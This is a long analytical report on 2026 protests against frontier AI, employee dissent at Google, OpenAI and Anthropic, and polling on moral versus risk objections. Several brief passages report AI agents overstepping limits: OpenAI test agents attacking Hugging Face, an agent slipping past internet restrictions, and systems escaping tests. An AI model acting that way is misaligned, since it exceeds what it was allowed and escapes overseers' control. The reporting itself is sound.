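Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and joined the November protest outside its offices. KQED reported that he had accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". In London, Sheremet similarly said that the head of DeepMind had admitted everyone might die but kept building the technology. An online petition, *We Did Not Consent*, calls for a halt to AGI until safeguards, democratic oversight and global governance are in place.

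These are objections to imposed risk, and they fit the conditional pause less well than they first appear to. In the example of the five companies, each one exposes the public to a 2 per cent chance of death every year. If doing that without permission is wrong, it is still wrong when four rivals do it too, just as drunk driving is still wrong when other drivers are drunk. On that view, each company ought to stop at once. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar point when he wrote "They could just stop" about chief executives who had asked Washington for a way to slow the industry, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

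A protester can hold both views by treating the conditional pause as second best. If no company will stop alone, a promise to stop together is at least worth having. But the protester is then asking a company for less than it owes if the argument about consent is right.

In the paperwork for its share sale, Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Pho. Investors who read the warning could decide whether the likely profit was worth the danger, so they were taking a risk in Langdon Winner's sense. Everyone else faces the same danger, if it exists, but hasn't consented to it and can't avoid it by not buying the shares.

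One Stop AI supporter gave a reason based on risk for the group's demand for a permanent ban. The protester told KTVU that nobody had proof that a system smarter than people would "stay safe forever", and that without such proof the companies should never build one. Proof of safety would in principle end this objection, but in practice no one could prove that a system would stay safe forever. A person who requires that certainty would naturally demand a permanent ban, even without a moral objection to intelligent machines.

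By November many protesters were objecting more narrowly to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train better versions of themselves. UA.News reported that Sydney von Arx of the group Ban RSI said AI systems should not create other AI systems. Other people carried signs calling RSI a "really stupid idea" and chanted "build it at a human pace" about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. That chant, reported in Africanews' *US* (2026), allows for the possibility that somebody will eventually build superintelligence.

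The crowd also chanted for "human control", which is harder to classify. Some people want to keep control because a machine that escapes it might kill them. Others may think that people should govern themselves even if a machine would govern more safely and wisely. Proof that the machine is safe would satisfy only the first group.

### Complaints about AI that works

Many other complaints do not depend on an accident happening. PauseAI warns on a web page that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do the work of lawyers, radiologists, translators and everyone else whose job requires a screen. If they succeed, perfect safety will not save translators' jobs. Translators may even lose their jobs sooner, since employers would prefer a reliable system. This is a moral objection by the safety test. It is also usually proportional, because many workers would accept the technology if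 they kept a fair share of what it earned.

Licences and payment could satisfy artists who object to companies training models on their work without permission, but not those who dislike machine-made art in principle. One sign at the July march read "Stop slop", using the popular insult for low-quality AI-made material. The conditional pause would do little for artists or translators, because companies could keep selling the systems that already compete with them.

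At the October rally in San Francisco, one placard read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Marchers in September had also mentioned data centres' electricity use and its effect on the climate. A company could address much of this complaint by using cleaner power and less water, without changing what it builds. Another October placard, "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", was about who makes the decisions, an objection that clean power or proof of safety would not resolve.

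The organisers of the New York protest in November, Stop Funding Billionaires, objected to an ordinary financial risk. They argued that early investors could sell their Anthropic shares at a profit, while pension funds that automatically buy shares in large companies would be left with the losses if the price fell. The group could have made the same argument about an overpriced company in another industry.

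Others in New York objected to surveillance and war. One flag read "FREEZE AI: END ICE, END WAR" (ICE is the federal immigration police). Wilkins reported that the American military had used Claude in its war against Iran. An arrested protester accused AI companies of profiteering. This objection is stronger when AI is more reliable, because an army wants a model that follows orders and makes no mistakes. Research that makes AI more obedient could therefore make it more useful for the purposes these protesters oppose.

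Early in 2026 the organisers of the QuitGPT boycott asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because OpenAI's president had donated to a political group that supports President Trump, and because the immigration police used a hiring tool built on OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The organisers claimed more than a million participants, but their count included people who had only signed up or shared a message.

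Many OpenAI customers switched to Claude. That is a small victory for people who object to OpenAI's politics, but it may not reduce the risk of extinction that others fear, because the money moves to another competitor in the AI race.

### One complaint or all of them

Organisers disagree about whom to invite. Those who want a broad coalition argue that most people can picture losing a job or seeing a faked video of themselves, but a warning that software may destroy humanity bewilders them. They say people who join for a familiar reason may later take the larger danger seriously. They also argue that small victories would keep up morale, while campaigners who only warn of doom may exhaust their listeners.

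One PauseAI member used to think that people who want to pause AI for any reason might come to worry about extinction. The member compared this with veganism, saying that people who give up meat for the climate often come to care about the animals.

This member changed their mind after about a year at PauseAI's international organisation. The organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, which had about 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody seemed to respond. A few media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The member concluded that recruiting people for other reasons was harder than it looked and that, even if it had worked, it would have taken the movement in the wrong direction. They argued that PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it did. It could still protest about a current event, such as DeepMind's alleged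 failure to keep a safety promise, as long as the speeches and signs explained that extinction was the reason to care.

The evidence about recruitment is limited. Artists may have ignored PauseAI because it had no ties to them and was asking for help with its own cause. A group that had spent a year fighting for artists' copyrights might have recruited more of them.

The point about direction is stronger. A company can settle with artists by paying them and with neighbours by moving a data centre, and then train a more powerful model with fewer opponents. The coalition against the cat experiments did not have this problem because everyone in it wanted the same study to end. Members of an AI coalition want different things, and a government could satisfy many of them without slowing the research.

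A narrow demand can also attract people whom a broad one would put off. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) said he would not have joined the July march if it had been about the vague idea that AI is bad. He came because he found the conditional pause elegant. He is only one marcher, and many others that day complained about rents, layoffs and the environment.

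The groups are less strict in practice than this argument suggests. On its page about jobs, PauseAI starts with unemployment and then calls it "only the tip of the iceberg", which is the approach its member had rejected. Its British branch marched in London with another organisation, Pull the Plug. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the October rally, although Irreplaceable wants to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" of every kind. That rally drew only about two dozen people in San Francisco, but Irreplaceable reached 50 cities within three months of its launch, which no group that spoke mainly about extinction had done. Unions and civil rights organisations already had members in those cities, so the broader message doesn't fully explain that growth.

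### Threats and the attack on Sam Altman's home

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco headquarters. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told the police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI said the co-founder had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI's American branch said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began.

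On 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The police suspected a 20-year-old man who had also allegedly tried to smash the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. In one, he wrote that it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. He had asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting there.

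Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI's American director, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. Stop AI said it had removed both of its founders in 2025. Reichstadter nevertheless returned to an AI company in November 2026, when police arrested him outside Anthropic. Pho still described him as Stop AI's co-founder.

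Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises these groups, argues that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody mentions violence. The worry is reasonable, because a person who believes that a few executives are about to kill 8 billion people may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replies that it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. He warns that ignoring people's concerns can lead to more extreme behaviour. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI thinks that nonviolent protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

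People can turn to violence without fearing extinction. Some opponents of animal testing used threats and arson against laboratories that posed no danger to the public. AI protesters' theory that companies are in a race gives them a practical reason to avoid violence, since an attack on one executive would leave his rivals free to continue.

### Incidents, insiders and marches

The protesters asked for a pause, and in 2026 some AI companies paused some of their work. The order of events gives little reason to think the marches caused this.

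According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. The break-in began while hundreds of people were marching through San Francisco, and the marchers could not have known about it. By the end of the month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking Washington to support an international way of slowing AI development. The letter came soon after the march, but Fortune (2026) attributed the alarm behind it to the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) pointed to that summer's leaps in AI capabilities.

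Like the marchers, the letter's signers said that no company could slow down alone. Trazzi had based his hunger strike on that idea ten months earlier. He may have helped to spread it, but people in the industry had worried about a race long before his protest outside DeepMind. But the signers asked for less than the marchers did. The Decoder noted that they wanted the ability to brake if necessary and did not call for a pause.

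On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training that summer. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause. Although this came days after the September march, the company attributed the pause to an agent that had slipped past internet restrictions on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported.

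These pauses were unexpected under the theory behind the conditional pause, since OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. An accident inside a company gives it more reason to pause because the company may lose control of its own systems, upset its customers and face lawsuits. A march doesn't cause the engineers the same immediate problem. Protests may have made the public more willing to take the accidents seriously, but they had gone on for more than a year before the break-in without producing a comparable pause.

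The order was similar in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down on 12 September, and OpenAI postponed its own sale of shares soon after, both before the march on the 17th, as Barmann (2026) noted in a preview of the march in *Tuesday Morning Topline*. By then, insiders were also making many of the protesters' arguments. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) observed that the calls to slow down were coming from people with the strongest incentives to keep racing. It also quoted a sceptic, the New York assemblymember Alex Bores, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

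Officials had their own reasons to act. The White House published its plan for national AI legislation in March, a few days before the first San Francisco march, so the march can't have caused the plan. President Trump wanted the law to limit AI companies' liability, which would probably not have pleased the marchers.

The White House accord of 29 September came twelve days after the march, but its contents suggest other influences. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had called for outside evaluators earlier that month, whereas the marchers had asked for a pause and a treaty. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it is not strictly a policy change. The following week, the New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI, where the witnesses included people from the laboratories and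 recent former employees, according to KSAT.

Protesters can fairly reply that influence is often indirect. Employees walk past them on the way to work, and some stop to talk. Hassabis's answer in January is the best example, because the question he was asked closely resembled the demand of the hunger strikers outside his office. But he made no formal commitment, and through late November 2026 no government had imposed the pause that the marchers wanted. Democrats had won control of the next Congress, and Africanews expected it to examine Anthropic more closely. If Congress passes a strict law in 2027, the election will be a possible cause as well as the protests.

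## What has moved employees of AI companies

When marchers in San Francisco asked the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit in September 2026, employees had been resigning over AI projects for eight years. Most early dissenters objected to a use of AI they thought wrong, usually a military one. Prominent resignations over the risk of catastrophe mostly came from 2024 onwards.

An employee who resigns in protest loses a salary and often a stake in the company. One who refuses a task keeps the job, at least for a while, and can delay the work if few colleagues are able or willing to take over. Signing a letter requires much less sacrifice, particularly when a thousand colleagues have signed it too, so a long list of names may reflect less conviction than a handful of resignations.

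### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Most employees outside the company's cloud division did not hear about it until February 2018. More than 4,000 then signed a petition telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to take Google out of "the business of war", according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). They wanted him to cancel the contract and, as Gray reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018), to publish and enforce a clear policy for the future.

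About a dozen Google employees resigned, and Gizmodo (2018) spoke to several of them. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that might lead to a killing, and some thought Google should do no military work at all. Others no longer trusted executives, who they felt had stopped listening. Google replied that the software only flagged images for a person to review and was intended to save lives. This addressed the worry about algorithms but not the objection to all military work, since a pacifist engineer would object to a drone strike even if a person had checked every image.

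Earlier that year, nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of a network. Google needed such features to win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) gives two accounts of the result. One source said a senior executive postponed the feature, and another said the engineers got its scope reduced. The air gap was not hard to build, so Google could have given the job to somebody else. But current and former employees thought the refusal had set off the larger protests, so the nine may have mattered more as an example to colleagues than for the labour they withheld.

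On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later, in *AI at Google: our principles*, Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. The promise about weapons was categorical, but Google would go ahead with other potentially harmful technologies if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The principles gave employees who objected to weapons most of what they wanted, but did not satisfy those who wanted Google to end all military work.

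The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the protest ended Google's involvement but not the project. Students had similarly forced missile guidance work out of MIT without ending it. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and also that it lacked some of the necessary certifications.

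### The contracts Google kept

Google's next big dispute over a contract ended very differently, with the dismissal of 28 employees. On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The protesters believed that Israel was using the services to harm Palestinians. Alba and Love reported in *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (2024) that the sit-ins lasted nearly ten hours and that police arrested nine people for trespassing. The dismissals followed the next day.

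Within a week, Google had fired about 50 employees, according to the activists' count in Axios' *Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024). Google said it fired them for disrupting the workplace, not for their opinions, though some of them denied disrupting anything. It also denied that the contract covered military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, and it kept the contract.

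A month later, nearly 200 people at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, signed a letter against military contracts. They asked its leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off any military users of DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to keep such users out. Four employees told TIME that, three months later, Google had done none of this. DeepMind's chief operating officer had assured staff at a meeting that the laboratory would not design AI for weapons or mass surveillance.

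The signers made up about 5 per cent of DeepMind's staff, the same share that had signed the Maven petition across Google, so the size of the petitions does not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. DeepMind's managers had much less power over the contracts, because Google's cloud division was selling the laboratory's technology along with its own. One employee told TIME, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more." When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's leaders had obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes or surveillance.

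On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its principles, almost six years and eight months after adopting it. In its place, the company promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and a Google colleague explained the change in a blog post. They cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. Companies usually give the same reason for not pausing as Google gave here for dropping a moral limit, namely competition between countries.

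### The Pentagon disputes of 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 put the company's management on the same side as many dissenting employees elsewhere. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already supplied the armed forces but would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to mass surveillance on moral grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was partly about risk. He said current models were not reliable enough for them, an objection that could lapse as the models improve.

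Staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to keep the same limits as Anthropic in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The Decoder counted about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450. By the time the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", there were nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of the two companies, signing in a personal capacity, also supported Anthropic's legal challenge in a court filing.

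OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic refused. On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its hardware and robotics staff, resigned, citing "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Early reports called her the head of robotics, but The Decoder (2026) later corrected this.

Her objection was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* reported that she wrote that AI "has an important role in national security", but that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. The News' *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that her issue was an announcement "rushed without the guardrails defined".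 She might have stayed if OpenAI had set clear limits and taken longer to decide. Her resignation did not cause the company's concession, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it before she left. Other employees had objected to the deal and customers were cancelling their subscriptions, and it is hard to say which worried Altman more.

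Google followed in April by agreeing to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the agreement before it became final, and the number later reached about a thousand, as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Under the agreement, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but legal experts thought the Pentagon had no enforceable duty to comply. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful government use.

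Google told staff it worked "proudly" with the military. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said workers with concerns had mostly been encouraged to trust the leadership to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web. She was particularly worried about AI agents, which can act with considerable independence. She compared the deal to handing over a powerful tool and giving up control over its use.

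The letter had about a quarter as many signatures as the Maven petition, from a much larger workforce. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven and is not the article's author, blamed layoffs and managers' hope that AI might replace engineers. She also said that after Maven the company had shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not even know about the Pentagon deal. Managers had learned from the employees' victory in 2018 what to prevent, just as other universities had learned from the loss of a grant at Cornell how to defend animal research.

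### Why a small contract is easier to give up

Greene first told Google's staff that Maven was worth $9 million, then admitted that the figure was wrong. Later reports put it at $15 million, with hopes that it would grow to $250 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $137 billion in 2018, so even $250 million would have been less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. Google could let the contract expire without breaking it or withdrawing a product from anyone else. Employees could also check whether Google had kept its word by seeing whether it renewed the contract.

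Nimbus was much larger, and by 2026 military work offered far more money than it had in 2018. The American government's budget request for 2027 included $54.6 billion for a single group working on autonomous warfare, according to The Next Web. Google's main rivals had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Google could lose future business and be treated as Anthropic had been if it refused. A company can therefore cancel a contract easily only while the contract is small and leads to little other business.

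OpenAI and Anthropic's main activity is training new frontier models. If either company stopped for good, it could keep selling its existing models for a while, but customers would leave as rivals released better ones. Its investors would lose a lot of money, and so would many of its employees, who own shares. Google could drop Maven and keep its main business, as cosmetics companies did when they gave up animal tests.

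This difference could explain why staff who objected to a military contract sometimes won while those who feared a catastrophe did not, even if it didn't matter whether they argued from morality or from risk. An engineer who thought it immoral to build intelligent machines would be asking OpenAI to give up the same business as one who thought the machines might kill everyone.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

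Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and then built one of its strongest competitors. Resigning over risk can therefore lead to another company competing to develop AI, which is not what protesters intend when they ask staff to quit.

The departures of 2024 were more public. In May Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of the company who led the team with him, left the same week without making that complaint. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic, another AI company, to continue the same kind of research.

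Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $1.7 million. Within days of journalists revealing the practice in May, the company released most former employees from these promises and said it would not take anyone's shares. The concession required little of the company and did not slow its research.

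On 4 June thirteen people published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, one worked at Google DeepMind, and one had previously worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories warned of dangers ranging from greater inequality to human extinction, and argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments lacked effective oversight.

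They wanted companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risk, give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

California adopted part of what the letter asked for in a September 2025 law that took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It does not give these employees a general right to share confidential information with the press. The letter may have helped, but California legislators were working on protections for AI whistleblowers before it appeared.

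### Leaving Anthropic and staying there

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. His reasons concerned both risk and how he wanted to live. He mentioned AI and biological weapons among several connected crises, and wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions.

Jacob Coxon, 27, warned of the danger of AI when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a thread quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards systems that could improve themselves. He thought many people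 at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to build such systems before someone less responsible did.

Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company's stock. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but complained that pressure to win would eventually make companies cut corners. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he later told CNN existing models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

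Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and wrote that nobody at the company yet had a plan for making superintelligence safe. But he thought Anthropic was doing its best, and he stayed.

The two men's jobs partly explain their different choices. Coxon had been making models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to what he feared. Hubinger's work is supposed to reduce the danger, and much of it requires access to the newest models, which few people outside a company can study closely. If he left, Anthropic would still build those models, and the person checking them might be less worried about the danger.

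An engineer who refuses to help aim a drone is less likely to accept that kind of reasoning, because if taking part is wrong, it is still wrong when a colleague would otherwise do the work. But most moral objectors at Google also kept their jobs. More than 4,000 people signed the petition against Maven, and about a dozen resigned over it. Some of those who stayed hoped to change the company from inside, and others presumably needed the salary.

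The case for staying is also easy to abuse. Suppose a safety researcher believes her work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Across 8 billion people, that saves an expected 8,000 lives. But her presence may also help the company recruit staff and reassure customers. If this speeds up the race enough to raise the chance of extinction by two in a million, the net effect of her staying is an expected 8,000 deaths. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. Her salary also gives her an incentive to believe the benefit is larger than the harm.

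Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei had publicly supported a slowdown since July, and AI systems had been escaping from tests all summer. There is little sign that Coxon's departure alone changed anything at Anthropic.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Amodei's earlier support came in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that employees of AI companies published after the attack on Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the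 tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Besides Amodei, the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Jan Leike of Anthropic. Staff at Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*.

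Some of the signatories decide what their companies build. A junior engineer who signs a letter against a contract is dissenting, but a chief executive who asks the government to help everyone slow down may be stating company policy. Managers who endorsed the letter also made it safe for their employees to sign. Most of the signatures are therefore weak evidence that employees had turned against their companies, though they are good evidence that fear of losing control of AI had become respectable inside the laboratories.

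In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, explains why so many people could agree to it. The signers asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause, and did not spell out the worst dangers. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI could therefore sign while hoping that the new controls would not become excessive, and Danny Sawyer of Google could sign although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, as The Decoder reported. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in his comment that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive.

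OpenAI said it agreed with the idea of potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised in these statements to slow its own work. Endorsing the letter committed them to less than Google's decision not to renew Maven did, because the signers had addressed their request to the US government and asked nothing of their employers. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the controls without waiting for the government.

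### Whether the street protests persuaded anyone

There is no direct evidence that a street protest caused any of these resignations, refusals or letters. The employees quoted in these accounts mention contracts, their managers' decisions, the speed of progress and the attack on Hugging Face, but none credits a march or a hunger strike. The dates also rule out some connections. Africanews reported the marchers' appeal for staff to leave OpenAI and Anthropic on 17 September, nine days after Coxon had resigned. He joined a protest only in November, when he no longer worked at an AI company.

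The closest thing to evidence comes from the Nimbus sit-ins, where the protesters were Google employees. One dismissed worker told reporters that support among colleagues had grown afterwards. That worker had an interest in saying so, and colleagues may have been reacting to the dismissals rather than to the argument about Israel.

A protest could still influence an employee who never mentions it. Several DeepMind researchers stopped to talk to the hunger strikers in London, and nobody knows what they thought a month later. AI researchers also have better job prospects than the workers whom a bishop urged to leave the Pantex bomb factory in 1981, so a similar appeal might have more effect on them. But when Coxon announced his own departure in a thread, he asked his colleagues whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", and did not tell them to resign.

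## What polls and experiments show about the two framings

Pollsters have asked Americans about animal experiments for a quarter century, and researchers have run experiments on how people react to protests and to arguments about new technology. This evidence concerns public opinion much more than employees or laws.

### Twenty-five years of questions about animal tests

Since 2001 Gallup has regularly asked Americans whether medical testing on animals is morally acceptable or morally wrong. Almost two-thirds accepted it in the first year, according to Gallup, and acceptance has fallen steadily since. This decline is unusual because Americans have become more permissive about most of the behaviours on Gallup's list. Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues* reported an even split in 2025, with 47 per cent on each side. The Washington Times (2026) reported that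 acceptance was 45 per cent in May 2026, the lowest so far.

The latest drop may be chance. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 4 points, and two polls of that size have to differ by about 6 points before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Americans also became more pessimistic about morals in general, with the share who thought the country's moral values were getting worse rising from 66 to 80 per cent in a year. But the fall of nearly 20 points since 2001 is far too large to be sampling error.

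Gallup does not ask people for their reasons, so the decline does not show that more of them object categorically. In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, 57 per cent of Americans accepted buying clothes made of animal fur, 12 points more than accepted medical testing on animals. This is odd, because someone who weighed the animals' suffering against the benefit to people would presumably accept animal testing for a cancer drug more readily than a fur coat. Perhaps people imagine that laboratories cause more pain than fur farms, or doubt that the tests help patients.

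The decline in acceptance is also hard to attribute to protests. It continued after the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences collapsed in 2014, and people may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to activists.

### Polls on slowing AI

Pollsters tend to ask what the government should do about AI, not whether the research is wrong. In April and May 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI's development, while nine per cent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

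That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The 64 per cent includes people who want proof first, which is a risk objection, and people who say "never", who may object categorically or may just doubt that such proof is possible.

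Neither poll asked about the conditional pause that protesters have demanded from AI companies. Gallup's respondents supported rules, which a government could write without stopping AI development. Gallup also mentioned only one drawback, slower progress, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had added that China would not slow down.

Agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds and requires no further action. According to Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026), Gallup asks people to judge the morality of animal testing regardless of whether it should be legal. Someone who calls the tests wrong may therefore still oppose a ban, take medicines tested on animals and dislike people who picket laboratories. The AI polls did cover policy, but respondents did not have to say whether AI mattered more than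 rent, or whether protesters should block a company's doors. Sixty-four per cent of American adults is about 170 million people, but the largest march in San Francisco drew about 400.

These polls cannot show whether moral or risk objections are more popular, because Gallup asked about a familiar practice involving animals, while the Future of Life Institute asked about a machine that nobody has built.

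### A categorical objection in the language of risk

People who oppose genetically modified (GM) food often cite risks such as toxins, allergies and damage to wildlife, although *Rationalizing the GMO Debate* cites long-term studies that found no more harm from GM crops than from other plant breeding. Opposition to GM food has lasted much longer than the fears about gene splicing in Cambridge, which faded as estimates of the danger fell.

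In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) argued that many opponents would object even if the food were safe. They surveyed Americans online in the summer of 2013 and kept 859 who passed two attention checks. Each person agreed or disagreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, including "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

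Scott and colleagues excluded 56 people who had contradicted themselves. Of the remaining 803, 515 (64 per cent) opposed the technology. Of those opponents, 366 (71 per cent) agreed that it should be prohibited regardless of benefits and risks, and the researchers called them absolutists. When asked to imagine someone eating, for example, a modified tomato, absolutists reported an average disgust of 5.48 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters.

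If respondents mean what they say, a campaign can argue from risk while many of its supporters would object whatever the risk. New safety data would then change few minds, because safety was not these supporters' main complaint.

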